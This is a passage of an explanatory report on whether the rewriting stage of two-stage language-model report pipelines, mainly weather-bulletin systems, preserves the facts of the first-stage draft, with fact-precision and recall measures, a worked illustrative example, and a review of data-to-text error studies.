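# Whether a second language-model stage that rewrites a report for style keeps the facts of the first

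## Two-stage reports and what it means to keep the facts

A two-stage report is a text that two language-model agents write in turn. The first stage reads source data, such as a table of hourly weather forecasts, and writes an analysis of it, called the draft. The second stage rewrites the draft for a particular reader, tone or format, and the result is called the rewrite. Designers have built systems like this for weather, finance and open data, usually assuming that the second stage changes only the wording. To test that assumption, one must first decide what counts as a fact and what the rewrite should agree with.

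A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. "Agent" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word only for models that direct their own steps and choose their own tools. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the steps in advance. By that standard, most two-stage reports are produced by the simplest kind of workflow, prompt chaining, in which each model call works on the output of the previous one. One of Anthropic's examples is writing marketing copy and then translating it, which is close to the case here. The designers of the reporting systems still call each stage an "agent", so this report does too.

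Programs that turn tables into prose are older than language models, and weather was an early subject for them. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how meteorologists write forecasts manually, after studying the output of numerical models, comparing it with observations and discussing it. The paper's own system is a single model trained to write reports directly from weather maps, so there is no draft whose facts a second stage could change.

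In *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025), ordinary software collects the forecast table and computes six-hour and daily summaries, an agent called the Meteorologist writes the analysis, and an agent called the Writer adapts it. The paper states without qualification that the "Writer does not change facts from the Meteorologist."

Other systems divide the work in similar ways. In *A2P-Vis* (2025) an analyzer draws charts and picks out findings, and a presenter puts them in order, writes the narrative and polishes the prose. The last agent in *PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analysing open data, simplifies technical terms for readers with a high-school education. The financial pipeline in *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025) uses a data analyst, a business analyst, a report writer and a validator,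 in that order.

### Why designers split the work

Splitting the work into two stages lets one analysis serve many readers. Users of the weather system choose a tone, a length and a field of application, and the Writer adapts the same analysis for a power engineer, an urban planner or an agronomist. Without the split, each reader would need a separate analysis of the table, and those analyses might disagree. The financial report writer has a related purpose, to produce text that a company can put into a financial report with little or no revision.

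Separate parts are also easier to replace. Sukhorukov and colleagues store their weather tables so that they can run different "meteorologists" over the same frozen sample. *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a sister system and counts modularity among its strengths, since a developer can improve one agent without disturbing the rest. But once somebody swaps in a new Writer, tests of the old one are of little use for judging the new one.

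The remaining reason is that a model may solve a problem less well when it has to format its answer at the same time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, sometimes letting them choose the format and sometimes requiring JSON (a structured data format), XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open-weight models, which anybody can download, lost accuracy on average when a format was required. When the models instead answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 6.8 percentage points, and fell significantly in only two. However, three of the four commercial models had lost almost no accuracy when a format was required.

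*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the commercial models seemed unaffected only because the problems were too easy. On hard competition mathematics with a long JSON template to fill in, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers ran out of room, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed (89.3% to 88.7%). On still harder problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. Haiku recovered to 82% when it reasoned first and filled in the template afterwards. Separating the two jobs therefore helps, but how much depends on how close the model is to its limits, and a strong model writing up a five-day forecast may not be close to them.

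Neither experiment shows that the second stage is harmless, because both score only a single final answer, a number or a letter, while a draft about the weather contains a dozen or more statements. Reformatting could preserve the main figure every time and still lose half of the other statements. The weather system also does not cleanly separate analysis from formatting, because its Meteorologist already has to return its analysis in four named fields: summary, proof, keywords and warnings.

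### Agreement with the draft and agreement with the data

A rewrite can match its draft perfectly and still be wrong, because the draft can be wrong. People who ask whether a system "keeps the facts" often don't distinguish between agreement with the draft and agreement with the source data.

Translators are used to distinguishing faithfulness to a source from truth. In 2018, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group at W3C, the web standards body, published a catalogue of more than a hundred translation errors. In the catalogue, accuracy is a relation between the target text and the source text, so one can judge it only by looking at both. A faithful translation of a false sentence is accurate in this sense.

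Sukhorukov and colleagues published a draft that shows the problem. For Manila in October 2025, the Meteorologist described daily maxima of 27.6 to 31.8 °C as slightly below the normal of about 31.5 °C, but then contradicted this by concluding that there was "a mild warm anomaly". It also put "warm_anomaly" among the keywords. Sukhorukov and colleagues mention the keyword as a possible ambiguity and suggest refining the thresholds, but it seems to be an error. A Writer that repeated the warm anomaly in a bulletin would pass the first test but fail the second.

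The same drafts contain a less visible error. The tables hold forecasts, but the text describes them as weather that has already happened, even giving the millimetres of rain "recorded" on a given day. This may come from the prompt, since the sister system's sample prompt tells the model that it is summarising past or present weather, not generating a forecast. Here too, a faithful rewrite passes the mistake on to the reader.

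A Writer can also improve a report by changing a fact in the draft, as it would have by replacing "warm anomaly" with "slightly cooler than usual" in the Manila report. A careful rewriter could spot that error because the draft contradicts itself within one sentence. Most wrong numbers would not create such a contradiction, and the Writer generally has no table to check them against, since its input is the analysis and the user's preferences.

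Checking the final report only against the data is also not enough to show that the second stage kept the facts of the first. The validator in the financial pipeline compares the final summary with the input figures and skips the text in between. That may catch a wrong figure, but the table doesn't contain judgements such as the likely cause of a storm. If the second stage drops such a judgement or states it with more certainty, a comparison with the table may miss the change. The claim that the Writer keeps the facts is about agreement with the draft, so testing it requires comparing the Writer's output with the draft.

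### Omission, alteration, addition and certainty shift

An omission is a fact in the draft that is missing from the rewrite. An alteration is a fact in the draft that the rewrite changes. An addition is a statement in the rewrite that has neither support nor a counterpart in the draft. These correspond fairly closely to omission, mistranslation and addition in the W3C catalogue. In its example of a mistranslation, a warning not to give a medicine in doses greater than 200 mg becomes an instruction to give it in doses greater than 200 mg, even though the number is unchanged.

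A certainty shift occurs when a claim keeps its subject matter but comes out more or less confident than it was. It could be called a kind of alteration, but it deserves its own name because every noun and number can stay in place, as when "may" becomes "will". *AGCD* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a category for it in a system whose agents describe weather maps in words to guide a forecasting model. The checking agent sorts faults into missing, distorted, contradictory and "overstated-causality", and the agent that merges the descriptions has to phrase its guesses about causes as guesses.

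Some omissions are acceptable. The catalogue counts a text as inaccurate only after "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications", and a planner who asks for three sentences has authorised many omissions. But a request about tone or length probably never authorises turning "likely" into a certainty.

### Fact precision and fact recall

To count errors one needs a unit. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses the "atomic unit", a short sentence with one piece of information in it. Once both texts are in pieces of that size, two fractions describe how they compare:

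fact precision = claims in the rewrite that the draft supports ÷ all claims in the rewrite

fact recall = claims in the draft that the rewrite keeps ÷ all claims in the draft

The draft supports a claim if it entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the draft is. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses both fractions to score long answers by language models, with documents from Wikipedia or a web search in place of the draft. It also divides the claims that fail into those that the evidence contradicts and those that it neither supports nor contradicts. Rewrites are easier to score in one respect, because the draft already lists the facts they should contain.

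It is easy to get perfect precision or perfect recall alone. A rewrite has perfect precision if it consists of one correct sentence, and perfect recall if it copies the whole draft and then adds ten invented claims. Omitting a claim lowers only recall, and adding an unsupported one lowers only precision. Altering a claim lowers both, because the rewrite then contains an unsupported claim and lacks one from the draft.

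Changes in certainty are harder to score because "it will rain" entails "it may rain", but not the reverse. If the rewrite changes "will" to "may", the draft still supports the weaker claim, so precision doesn't fall, but recall does. If the rewrite changes "may" to "will", precision falls, but a recall count based only on whether the rewrite entails the draft's claim still treats the claim as kept. The stricter count used below treats a claim as kept only if the rewrite also preserves its level of confidence.

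### The Da Nang draft and a constructed rewrite

The fullest draft that Sukhorukov and colleagues print is for Hải Châu, a district of Da Nang in Vietnam, and covers 20 to 25 October 2025. According to its main claims, 130.8 mm of rain fell on 23 October, and wind speeds reached 9.2 m/s. Humidity reached 96%, and daily maximum temperatures ranged from 24.3 to 28.2 °C, against a normal of 29.6 °C. The draft attributes the weather to a "likely" front or tropical disturbance and includes a potential for localized flooding. After the 23rd the rain decreased but did not stop.

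No system produced the following rewrite. It is constructed for illustration, as the sort of short bulletin that a busy reader might ask for:

> A front brings 130 mm of rain and gusts of 9.2 m/s on 23 October. Flooding is expected. Conditions are dry by 25 October.

| Claim in the rewrite | Counterpart in the draft | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A front is the cause | A "likely" front or tropical disturbance | Certainty shift, plus an omission |
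| 130 mm of rain on 23 October | 130.8 mm | Supported |
| Gusts of 9.2 m/s on 23 October | Wind speeds of up to 9.2 m/s | Alteration |
| Flooding is expected | A potential for localized flooding | Certainty shift |
| Dry by 25 October | Rain decreased but continued | Alteration |

Every number in the rewrite comes from the draft, so a check that only matched numbers would pass it. But the draft supports only one of the rewrite's five claims, so fact precision is 1/5, or 20%. (Rounding 130.8 to 130 seems fair for a bulletin.) The rewrite contains no additions. A new sentence such as "Schools will close on Thursday" would be an addition and would lower precision to 1/6.

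The gust error matters because wind speed and wind gust are separate columns in the forecast table, and the gust is the higher figure in every row that Sukhorukov and colleagues print. An engineer who took 9.2 m/s for the strongest gust would probably prepare for too little wind. The dry weather is wrong on both tests, since the draft has continuing rain and the table still has rain in the early hours of 25 October. This slip is understandable, because the draft ends with a transition towards "more stable conditions", which someone tidying up the sentence could easily change to "dry".

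The Meteorologist had good reason to leave two possible causes open, one frontal and one tropical, because the table has temperature, humidity, wind, rain and visibility but no storm tracks. The rewrite dropped the tropical cause, but news reports support it. *Typhoon Fengshen weakens into tropical depression, heavy rain batters central region* (Viet Nam News, 2025) places the remains of the typhoon about 80 km off Da Nang at 1 am on 23 October. *Cold air weakens storm but triggers heavy rain across central Vietnam*, from the national broadcaster VOV, reports that forecasters expected the storm's circulation, a cold front and easterly winds to bring torrential rain together.

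Fact recall is measured here over seven main claims in the draft: the rain, the wind, the humidity, how temperatures compared with normal, the cause, the flood risk and the continuing rain. The rewrite keeps only the first. It omits the humidity and temperatures, alters the wind and the continuing rain, and overstates the cause and the flood risk. Recall is therefore 1/7, about 14%. Under the looser count, where an overstated claim still covers a cautious one, the cause and the flood risk also count as kept, and recall is 3/7, about 43%. Published recall figures for the same pair of texts can therefore differ this much because of the counting rule alone.

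Recall also depends on how the draft is divided into claims. If "decreased but continued" is split into two claims, the first survives, because a reader who knows of 130 mm on the 23rd and dry weather on the 25th can work out that the rain decreased. Strict recall is then 2/8. Covering that one claim takes two statements from the rewrite together. *LongRecall* (2025) treats this as a basic difficulty of measuring recall, since in principle any combination of statements might cover a claim, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Five statements already allow 31 combinations. Models can divide text into claims fairly reliably when the categories are fixed in advance. In the WeatherSyn project, Zheng and colleagues had a model sort the contents of 1,292 weather reports into set types of claim, and it achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 94% against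 annotations that people had corrected. The same formula gives 1/6 for the Da Nang rewrite.

So far every fact has counted equally, with humidity counting as much as flood risk. Jafari and colleagues propose having a model rate each fact for relevance and salience, converting the ratings into a weight between 0 and 1, and dividing the total weight of the facts kept by the total weight of all the facts. With weights invented for a city planner (1 for the rain and the flood risk, 0.75 for the continuing rain, 0.5 for the wind and the cause, 0.25 for humidity and temperature), the rewrite keeps 1 out of 4.25, or 24% of the total weight. For a wind farm operator, the weights might be 1 for the wind, 0.5 for the cause, 0 for humidity and 0.25 for everything else, and the same three sentences would keep 10%.

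## What weather-report systems claim and what they tested

The Da Nang bulletin above is invented because Sukhorukov and colleagues do not print a real one next to its draft. They do describe how their system turns a table of hourly forecasts into a finished report, and the description suggests some places where facts could change.

### From hourly tables to a finished report

The software that prepares the tables, called the Assistant, fetches an hourly forecast from OpenWeather, a commercial data service, and monthly climate normals from Meteostat, an archive of weather records. It also looks up the place's elevation and a short description from Wikipedia if there is one. Each row of the forecast covers one hour and gives the general conditions (such as rain or clouds), temperature, "feels like" temperature, dew point, humidity, wind speed, wind direction, gusts, precipitation and visibility.

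The Assistant then groups the hours into blocks of six hours and of one day. For each block it averages the temperature, humidity and wind speed, adds up the precipitation, and notes the highest and lowest temperatures. Wind direction needs more care because compass bearings wrap around at 360°. The ordinary average of 350° and 10° is 180°, a south wind, even though both winds came from almost due north. So the Assistant averages the sines and cosines of the bearings and converts the result back to an angle:

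average direction = atan2(mean of sin θ, mean of cos θ)

For 350° and 10°, this correctly gives 0°. The daily table leaves out wind direction because even this kind of average could mislead over a whole day.

The Meteorologist gets the daily, six-hour and hourly tables for forecasts shorter than five days, but only the daily and six-hour tables for forecasts of five to ten days. Leaving out the hourly table, which is the largest, saves tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and keeps the model from concentrating on that table. But the six-hour and daily tables have no gust column, so the draft of a week-long forecast has no basis for a gust figure. If a wind farm operator wants gusts in that report, the Writer has no gust data to use either.

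The Meteorologist returns four fields. The summary describes the weather in several paragraphs, and the proof lists patterns in the tables that support the summary. The keywords are three to five tags, such as "heavy_rain", and each should match something in the proof. The warnings are optional and cover hazards. Sukhorukov and colleagues list pressure tendencies among the patterns that the proof should point to, but pressure is not among their hourly variables, and the tables they print have no column for it. Asking a model for evidence that its input lacks is risky, though it seems to have done no harm here, since the only proof they print doesn't mention pressure.

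The Writer receives this analysis and the user's preferences, and returns a JSON file with three parts: a header with a title and short preamble, the four analysis fields, and a copy of the tables behind the text. Sukhorukov and colleagues describe the analysis fields as forwarded "with minimal stylistic edits". That seems to conflict with the Writer's other job, adapting the report to its reader, particularly if the user has asked for a short one. The file contains only the edited fields, so readers can check the report against the tables but not against the unedited analysis.

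### The promise and the four test locations

Sukhorukov and colleagues say in both their overview of the system and their description of the Writer that the Writer does not change the facts. Both times they present this as part of the design, without explaining how the system enforces it. The safeguards they list are technical. Before it calls a model, the software validates the input file and confirms that the required fields are present. These checks would catch a missing summary but not a summary with the wrong rainfall. Presumably the Writer's prompt includes an instruction to keep the facts, but they don't print the prompt.

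Their evidence comes from four places with different climates: Cork in Ireland, Manila, Chennai in India, and the Da Nang district. Each forecast covers about 120 hours in late October 2025. They judged whether the summary agreed with the tables, whether the keywords matched the patterns in the data, and whether the proof and warnings were adequate. All three criteria compare text with data. They report no comparison of a draft with its rewrite and no count of errors, and they show no passage before and after the Writer edited it. They also don't say whether the texts they print are drafts or rewrites. These are probably drafts, because they have the Meteorologist's field names and lack the Writer's title and preamble.

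The evidence about the first stage is also limited. Sukhorukov and colleagues don't say who judged the reports or on what scale. For places in the United States, their system can also consult the discussions that National Weather Service forecasters publish, but none of the four places is in the United States. They conclude that the six-hour and daily tables improved performance but give no results for the system without them.

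A demonstration like this can show that a system runs from end to end and produces readable text, and it can reveal individual mistakes, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they happen. If the Writer changed a fact in half of its reports, four reports in a row would still contain no changed facts one time in sixteen. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reports contain a changed fact, one would need about 300 randomly chosen reports without a single change. Sukhorukov and colleagues could easily run such a test, because their Meteorologist and Writer are separate services and the system stores its weather tables. They would save each draft, send it to the Writer with several different requests, and compare the results with the draft.

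The paper contains one accidental example of rewording. The generated summary for Chennai has wind speeds rising from about 3.3 m/s to over 10 m/s and ends with "cooler, drier, and windier conditions". Sukhorukov and colleagues' own short heading for this case describes a transition "from humid/windy to cooler and drier". The heading omits the increase in wind and places the wind at the start of the period, when it was light. This error may come partly from the generated summary, which also calls the early period windy, but it is the kind of error worth testing the Writer for.

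### Errors that a faithful Writer would pass on

Sukhorukov and colleagues report that "no false descriptions are observed" in the summaries. The Manila text, which finds a warm anomaly in temperatures slightly below normal, is already hard to reconcile with that. Its keywords also include "clear_sky", which nothing in the summary supports. The summary describes scattered showers, and all nine of the hourly rows in print for Manila list clouds or rain. (More than a hundred other rows are not in print, so there may have been clear hours.)

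The Da Nang summary says that daily maxima below the October normal suggest "a mild cooling trend". This reasoning is wrong, because a week can be cooler than normal without getting cooler as it goes on. The same sentence also describes the temperatures as relatively stable. The conclusion may be right by luck, since the table shows 26 °C early on 20 October and 24.3 °C at nearly the same hour on 25 October. A Writer that shortened the sentence to "temperatures will fall" would be faithful to the draft, but readers of the bulletin could not tell how weak the reasoning was.

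In the Chennai summary, the model may have confused wind speed with gusts, the same error as in the constructed Da Nang bulletin. The summary gives wind speeds of over 10 m/s by 24 October. Sukhorukov and colleagues print five hours of data for that day, in which the wind speed stays between 5.3 and 7 m/s, while the gusts are all above 9.5 m/s and mostly above 10. The summary could still be right if the wind was stronger earlier in the day.

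The keywords have a more consistent problem. In three of the four places, the summary gives a weather front as one of two possible explanations, but the keywords list the front without the alternative.

| Place | Explanation in the summary | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Cork | A weak frontal system "or changing synoptic flow" | frontal_passage |
| Chennai | "a passing weather system or frontal boundary" | frontal_passage |
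| Da Nang | "a moist frontal system or tropical disturbance" | frontal_passage |

These are certainty shifts, and they occur in the first stage, when the model condenses its own analysis into keywords. The Writer then receives both the analysis and the keywords. If it builds a headline from the keywords, such as "Front brings heavy rain to Da Nang", the headline matches them but is more confident than the analysis. Sukhorukov and colleagues want to use the keywords to check that a report is consistent, but here the keywords are less accurate than the text they are meant to check.

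### A Writer with more to write

In the sister system, the Writer has more freedom. Its Meteorologist returns a summary, a causal explanation, a rating of its own confidence and any warnings. The Writer turns these into a title, an introduction that combines the outlook with the explanation and warnings, and descriptions of the main weather variables, all in the style of an official bulletin. A third agent, the Illustrator, writes code to plot the data, and the system puts everything into a PDF. In this paper, Sukhorukov and colleagues do not repeat the promise about facts.

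Preserving the draft's facts would be harder if the Writer had to add an introduction and descriptions of variables than if it only lightly edited a summary. A reader can compare an edited summary with the original, but a new introduction has no single counterpart in the draft, and the Writer must choose what to include and how to connect the parts. The descriptions of variables are also risky because the analysis may contain little about a variable the Writer has to describe, such as humidity. The Writer would then have to write something vague or add something that the draft doesn't support.

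The confidence rating could also get lost. Sukhorukov and colleagues do not list it among what goes into the introduction or the final PDF. If a draft gives an outlook with low confidence and the Writer repeats only the outlook, readers may take it for a firm forecast, even if its wording is unchanged. A hedge inside the sentence, such as "possibly", would be a little harder to drop by accident.

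The evidence for this system is even weaker. Sukhorukov and colleagues report that it identified a cold front on a coast and explained unusual rain inland, but they leave quantitative evaluation to future work.

### How often models misreport weather data

In the 2000s, the SumTime projects paired weather data with written descriptions of it and studied which facts and words a computer-written forecast should use. Researchers have since counted the errors that language models make when they write directly from data, which is the first stage's job. The models of a few years ago were fluent but unreliable at this. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had three open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) write texts from five kinds of data, including OpenWeather forecasts. Human annotators and GPT-4 each found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the texts.

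Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the exercise with newer models on the same data. They had GPT-5.1 mark every incorrect, uncheckable or misleading statement. On the weather forecasts, GPT-4.1 made an average of 0.76 errors per text. The open Qwen3 models made 2.53 at 32 billion parameters, 3.37 at 8 billion and 6.10 at 1.7 billion. Weather was the hardest of the five subjects for every model except GPT-4.1, which made more errors on phone specifications (1.05 per text), though Song and colleagues describe weather as the hardest for all of them.

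With an average of 0.76 errors per text, fewer than 76% of the texts have an error, because some have several. If errors occurred independently, the share with at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.76), or about 53%. The share is probably lower, because errors probably cluster in the harder texts. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models a developer would choose today, which probably make fewer mistakes, but the sister system uses the even older GPT-4o.

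People also find it hard to agree on some of the errors. Song and colleagues had three annotators check 240 texts. Their agreement was high on incorrect facts, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was much lower on uncheckable and misleading statements. The "cooling trend" in Da Nang would probably count as misleading rather than incorrect, since every number in the sentence is correct.

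These counts cover only the first stage, and counting errors in the finished reports as well would not show how many the Writer introduced. If a two-stage system's drafts contained 0.76 errors on average and its finished reports contained 0.90, the Writer could have added 0.14 errors per report and corrected none, or it could have corrected 0.30 and introduced 0.44.

### How other weather systems test accuracy

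Several other groups have recently built systems or benchmarks for weather writing, and they generally tested accuracy more thoroughly than Sukhorukov and colleagues did. None tested a rewriting stage by itself.

Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) score style and facts separately in *AFDBench*. They collected 7,732 forecast discussions by National Weather Service meteorologists and trained a small model to write similar ones from AI-generated forecast data. Their style score uses a list of eleven professional terms, such as "trough" and "advection", and measures how many of those in the human discussion also appear in the model's version. Training raised this score from 0.318 to 0.619, and raised a score for agreement with the input data from 0.881 to 0.940. By these measures, the model learned to sound much more like a forecaster without agreeing less with the input data. *SynopticBench*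 (2026) uses the same kind of discussion to test models that write from images.

The agreement score is too lenient for that to be encouraging for two-stage systems. One third of the score depends on temperature, and a text gets full marks for that third if any number in it is within 3 °F of the input temperature, even if it also gives nine wrong temperatures. The other two thirds depend on whether the correct wind direction appears and whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the temperature check by mentioning a wide range of values. The score also doesn't penalise additions. In the example they print for Louisville, Kentucky, the model's reasoning mentions an approaching area of low pressure in the Ozarks, which a forecast for one place at one time couldn't have shown.

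Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether facts stay the same when the wording changes. To give their model more varied training examples, they had it write 40 versions of each report and sorted the claims in each day's forecast into categories. They kept only the days whose categories matched the human forecast exactly, then picked the ones with the most different wording. For example, "temperatures rebound" could replace "increasing temperatures". A developer could filter a Writer's output similarly, but the categories are coarse, so forecasts of a 3-degree and a 10-degree rise might both pass. The model also wrote all 40 versions from the weather maps rather than by rewriting a draft.

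On their final test, the best models reached an F1 score of about 0.6 against the human reports. That score combines errors in forecasting with errors in description, because the models had to predict four days of weather from maps of the current conditions and then describe it. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) removes the forecasting errors. Its model examines atmospheric data with software tools, and when it requests a forecast, it gets a reconstruction of the weather that actually followed. Any remaining errors come from how the model reads the data or writes about it.

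Yu and colleagues split the model's report and a National Weather Service discussion into claims, and have a model judge label each claim as supported, refuted or neutral with respect to the other text. Their recall is the share of the human discussion's claims that the model's report supports. Their precision differs from fact precision as defined above, because it ignores neutral claims:

precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims)

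Leaving neutral claims out of the precision formula makes sense when two people have written independently about the same weather, since a good report can mention things that the other leaves out. The formula would be wrong for a rewrite, where a claim without support in the draft is an addition. In an example that Yu and colleagues print, the judge labelled four claims as supported, one as refuted and four as neutral. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, by their formula, and 4/9, or 44%, if neutral claims count against the report.

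The refuted claim in that example is serious because the model described the Southeast of the United States as stable and largely dry, while the human forecasters expected a threat of severe weather there. The model repeated the error at the end of a long closing sentence, which the judge labelled as supported, presumably because the rest of it was right. A different judge treated the last clause as a separate claim and rejected it.

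Judges also disagreed in general. For the same set of reports from the best model, F1 was 0.31 with one judge, 0.62 with another and 0.74 with a third. When Yu and colleagues asked three meteorologists to label the same 100 claims, any two of them agreed on only 46% to 57%. Comparing a rewrite with its own draft should be easier, because most claims in the rewrite have an obvious counterpart in the draft. Even so, anyone who reports a single accuracy figure for a Writer should also report how well the judges agreed.

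Of the multi-agent systems, the one in *Optimizing Multi-Agent Weather Captioning via Text Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) does the most rewriting. Three agents analyse a series of weather measurements from the viewpoints of statistics, physics and meteorology. Another model merges their comments, and a further one uses them to revise a short description of the weather up to five times. If the description gets too long, a compression step removes "redundant modifiers" and merges repeated phrases. This step might wrongly remove modifiers that carry meaning, such as "likely" and "locally".

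Liu tested the system with and without some of these steps, and GPT-4o rated the overall quality of the results out of ten. The full system scored 8.69, compared with 8.12 when a single pass replaced repeated revision and 8.48 without the length limit. Scores for statistical accuracy also rose over successive revisions. This is some evidence that rewriting need not damage a report, but the conditions were favourable because the three agents return to the measurements in every round, while the Writer in the AI-Meteorologist gets only the draft. Liu also doesn't count facts lost or changed between versions, and a description could score higher for being clearer while losing a detail.

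*HVR-Met* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses the causes of extreme weather. After other agents have retrieved data, calculated indices, drawn maps and interpreted them, a Reporter, whose job resembles the Writer's, combines the findings into a document. With GPT-5, the final reports scored 3.94 out of 5 on average over 100 events, lower than any earlier stage (the maps, for example, scored 4.13). Each stage has its own marking criteria, so the scores are not comparable, and the lower score is not evidence that the Reporter made the results worse.

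Tang and colleagues also scored the final report after removing an agent. The score fell to 1.12 without the agent that plans the work. It was 3.20 without the one that checks the maps and 3.44 without the one that interprets the evidence. They never removed the Reporter or compared its document with the findings it received, so these tests don't show whether it keeps the facts.

In *EarthReach Agent*, a project of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a Generator describes weather charts for visually impaired scientists, and a second agent, the Evaluator, verifies that the description is scientifically accurate. The project's description includes no results, so it isn't clear how many errors the Evaluator catches. If a developer added a Writer after the Evaluator, the Evaluator wouldn't have checked the text that readers get.

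## Experiments with a single rewrite: lost, changed and added content

The weather projects never compared a draft with its rewrite, but researchers working with other kinds of text have. The most controlled comparisons come from systems in which code writes the draft by turning each known fact into a plain sentence. A model then only has to make the sentences read well. Because the experimenters know which facts are in the draft, they can count how many remain in the rewrite.

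### Smoothing sentences made from templates

Kasner and Dušek (2020) built a system of this kind in *Data-to-Text Generation with Iterative Text Editing*, four years before publishing their error counts for weather texts. Their data are triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Jennings Fountain, place of death, New Mexico Territory). Each relation has templates with gaps for the names, and filling one in gives "Albert Jennings Fountain died in New Mexico Territory." A text made only of such sentences is accurate but reads like a list.

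The system merges the sentences one at a time. It appends the template sentence for the next triple to the text so far and passes both to a small editing model. This model marks each word to keep or delete, and can insert a phrase before it. It has only 100 phrases to choose from, which leaves little room for invention. It proposes up to ten merged versions. A program discards every version that lacks a name or value from the data, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, scores the rest for fluency:

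score = (P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

Each P is the probability GPT-2 assigns to a token given the tokens before it. The nth root keeps longer texts from scoring worse because of their length. The version with the best score becomes the text for the next round. If no version passes the check, the system leaves the new sentence unmerged.

Kasner and Dušek tested this on encyclopedia facts and restaurant descriptions. The system kept its facts partly by changing very little. It left the sentence unmerged in 28% of steps for the encyclopedia and 54% for the restaurants. No text lost a name or value, because the check prevents it. For the encyclopedia, the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human versions, rose from 0.277 for the raw templates to 0.353 after merging. A model that wrote directly from the data reached 0.571.

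The guarantee also covers only the names and values, not the relations between them. One set of triples listed Polish as a language of Poland and Poland as the nationality of a man called Adam Koc. The system wrote that Polish is spoken in Poland, "where Adam Koc is spoken". The sentence contains every name, so it passed. Kasner and Dušek acknowledge that such errors occur but don't say how often.

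### Slot error rate

Researchers who work with this kind of data usually count errors with the slot error rate. A slot is one item of the input, such as a restaurant's price range. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define the rate as:

slot error rate = (missing values + added values + wrong values) ÷ all values in the input

One example describes a café called Cotto using seven slots: name, type, food, price, rating, area and a nearby landmark. A human writer left out the price and gave the area as the city centre instead of the riverside. One value is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2/7, or 29%.

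The slot error rate counts an altered value once, whereas the same error lowers both fact precision and fact recall. If a text adds nothing, the slot error rate is 1 minus recall. For the Da Nang bulletin, it would be 6/7 if overstated claims count as wrong values and 4/7 if they don't.

Dušek and colleagues used this measure on small models that write restaurant descriptions directly from data. Their main model had a slot error rate of 4.27%, almost all of it (4.11 points) from missing values. The model seems to have learned to omit values from its training data, human descriptions that had an error rate of 17.69% by the same automatic count. When Dušek and colleagues corrected the training data so that each description was paired with the facts it contained, the model's rate fell to 0.12%. The rate was 0.53% when they corrected only the omissions and 3.09% when they corrected only the additions.

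They also mention an earlier project, led by Howcroft, in which people paraphrased short texts. The paraphrases dropped about 5% of the values and changed about 10%, and only 61% contained exactly the intended content. The participants were paid volunteers rather than professional editors, but a Writer that kept 95% of a draft's facts might still do better than many people.

### Code for the analysis, a model for the prose

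A recent system with the same division of labour uses much stronger models. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) describes software from Eight Sleep that writes short comments on a user's sleep. Code compares each measurement with the user's average and uses a fixed rule to choose which one to report. It also looks up which possible causes, such as late caffeine, the user has logged. It puts the results in a short prompt, and one model call turns them into a title, an observation and a suggestion.

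Cheng and colleagues ran this on 280 nights of data from 20 users, with six models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, 0.7% of the numbers in the output were wrong or unsupported, and the worst model reached 2.0%. When the models instead had to do everything in a single call, given the data, the rules and some examples, between 3.4% and 38.9% of the numbers were wrong. In one illustration of such an error, the user slept 5 hours 47 minutes against an average of 6 hours 56 minutes, but the text gives the difference as 1 hour 38 minutes instead of 1 hour 9 minutes.

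This is good evidence that a model rarely changes numbers when it receives them ready for use. But the outputs are short, and the number check measures only precision, so it would not detect a missing fact. The drafts are also unusually clean because code writes them. When Cheng and colleagues had a model compare the measurements with the averages, the job closest to the Meteorologist's, the share of wrong numbers rose to 16.9%. When code did all the analysis and a model only wrote the packet of facts for the final writer, the share still rose to 4.8%. The weather systems use a model for both the analysis and the packet, so 0.7% is probably close to a best case for them.

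### Editing students' essays

Arguments and qualifications are harder than numbers to preserve in a rewrite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do to them, using 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original essays and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

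The models worked under five instructions: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, finishing an essay from its first paragraph, and expanding an essay. The last two require new content and provide little evidence about whether models keep the old.

To measure how revision changed the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and plotted how far it moved. The students' revisions moved the essays a little and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

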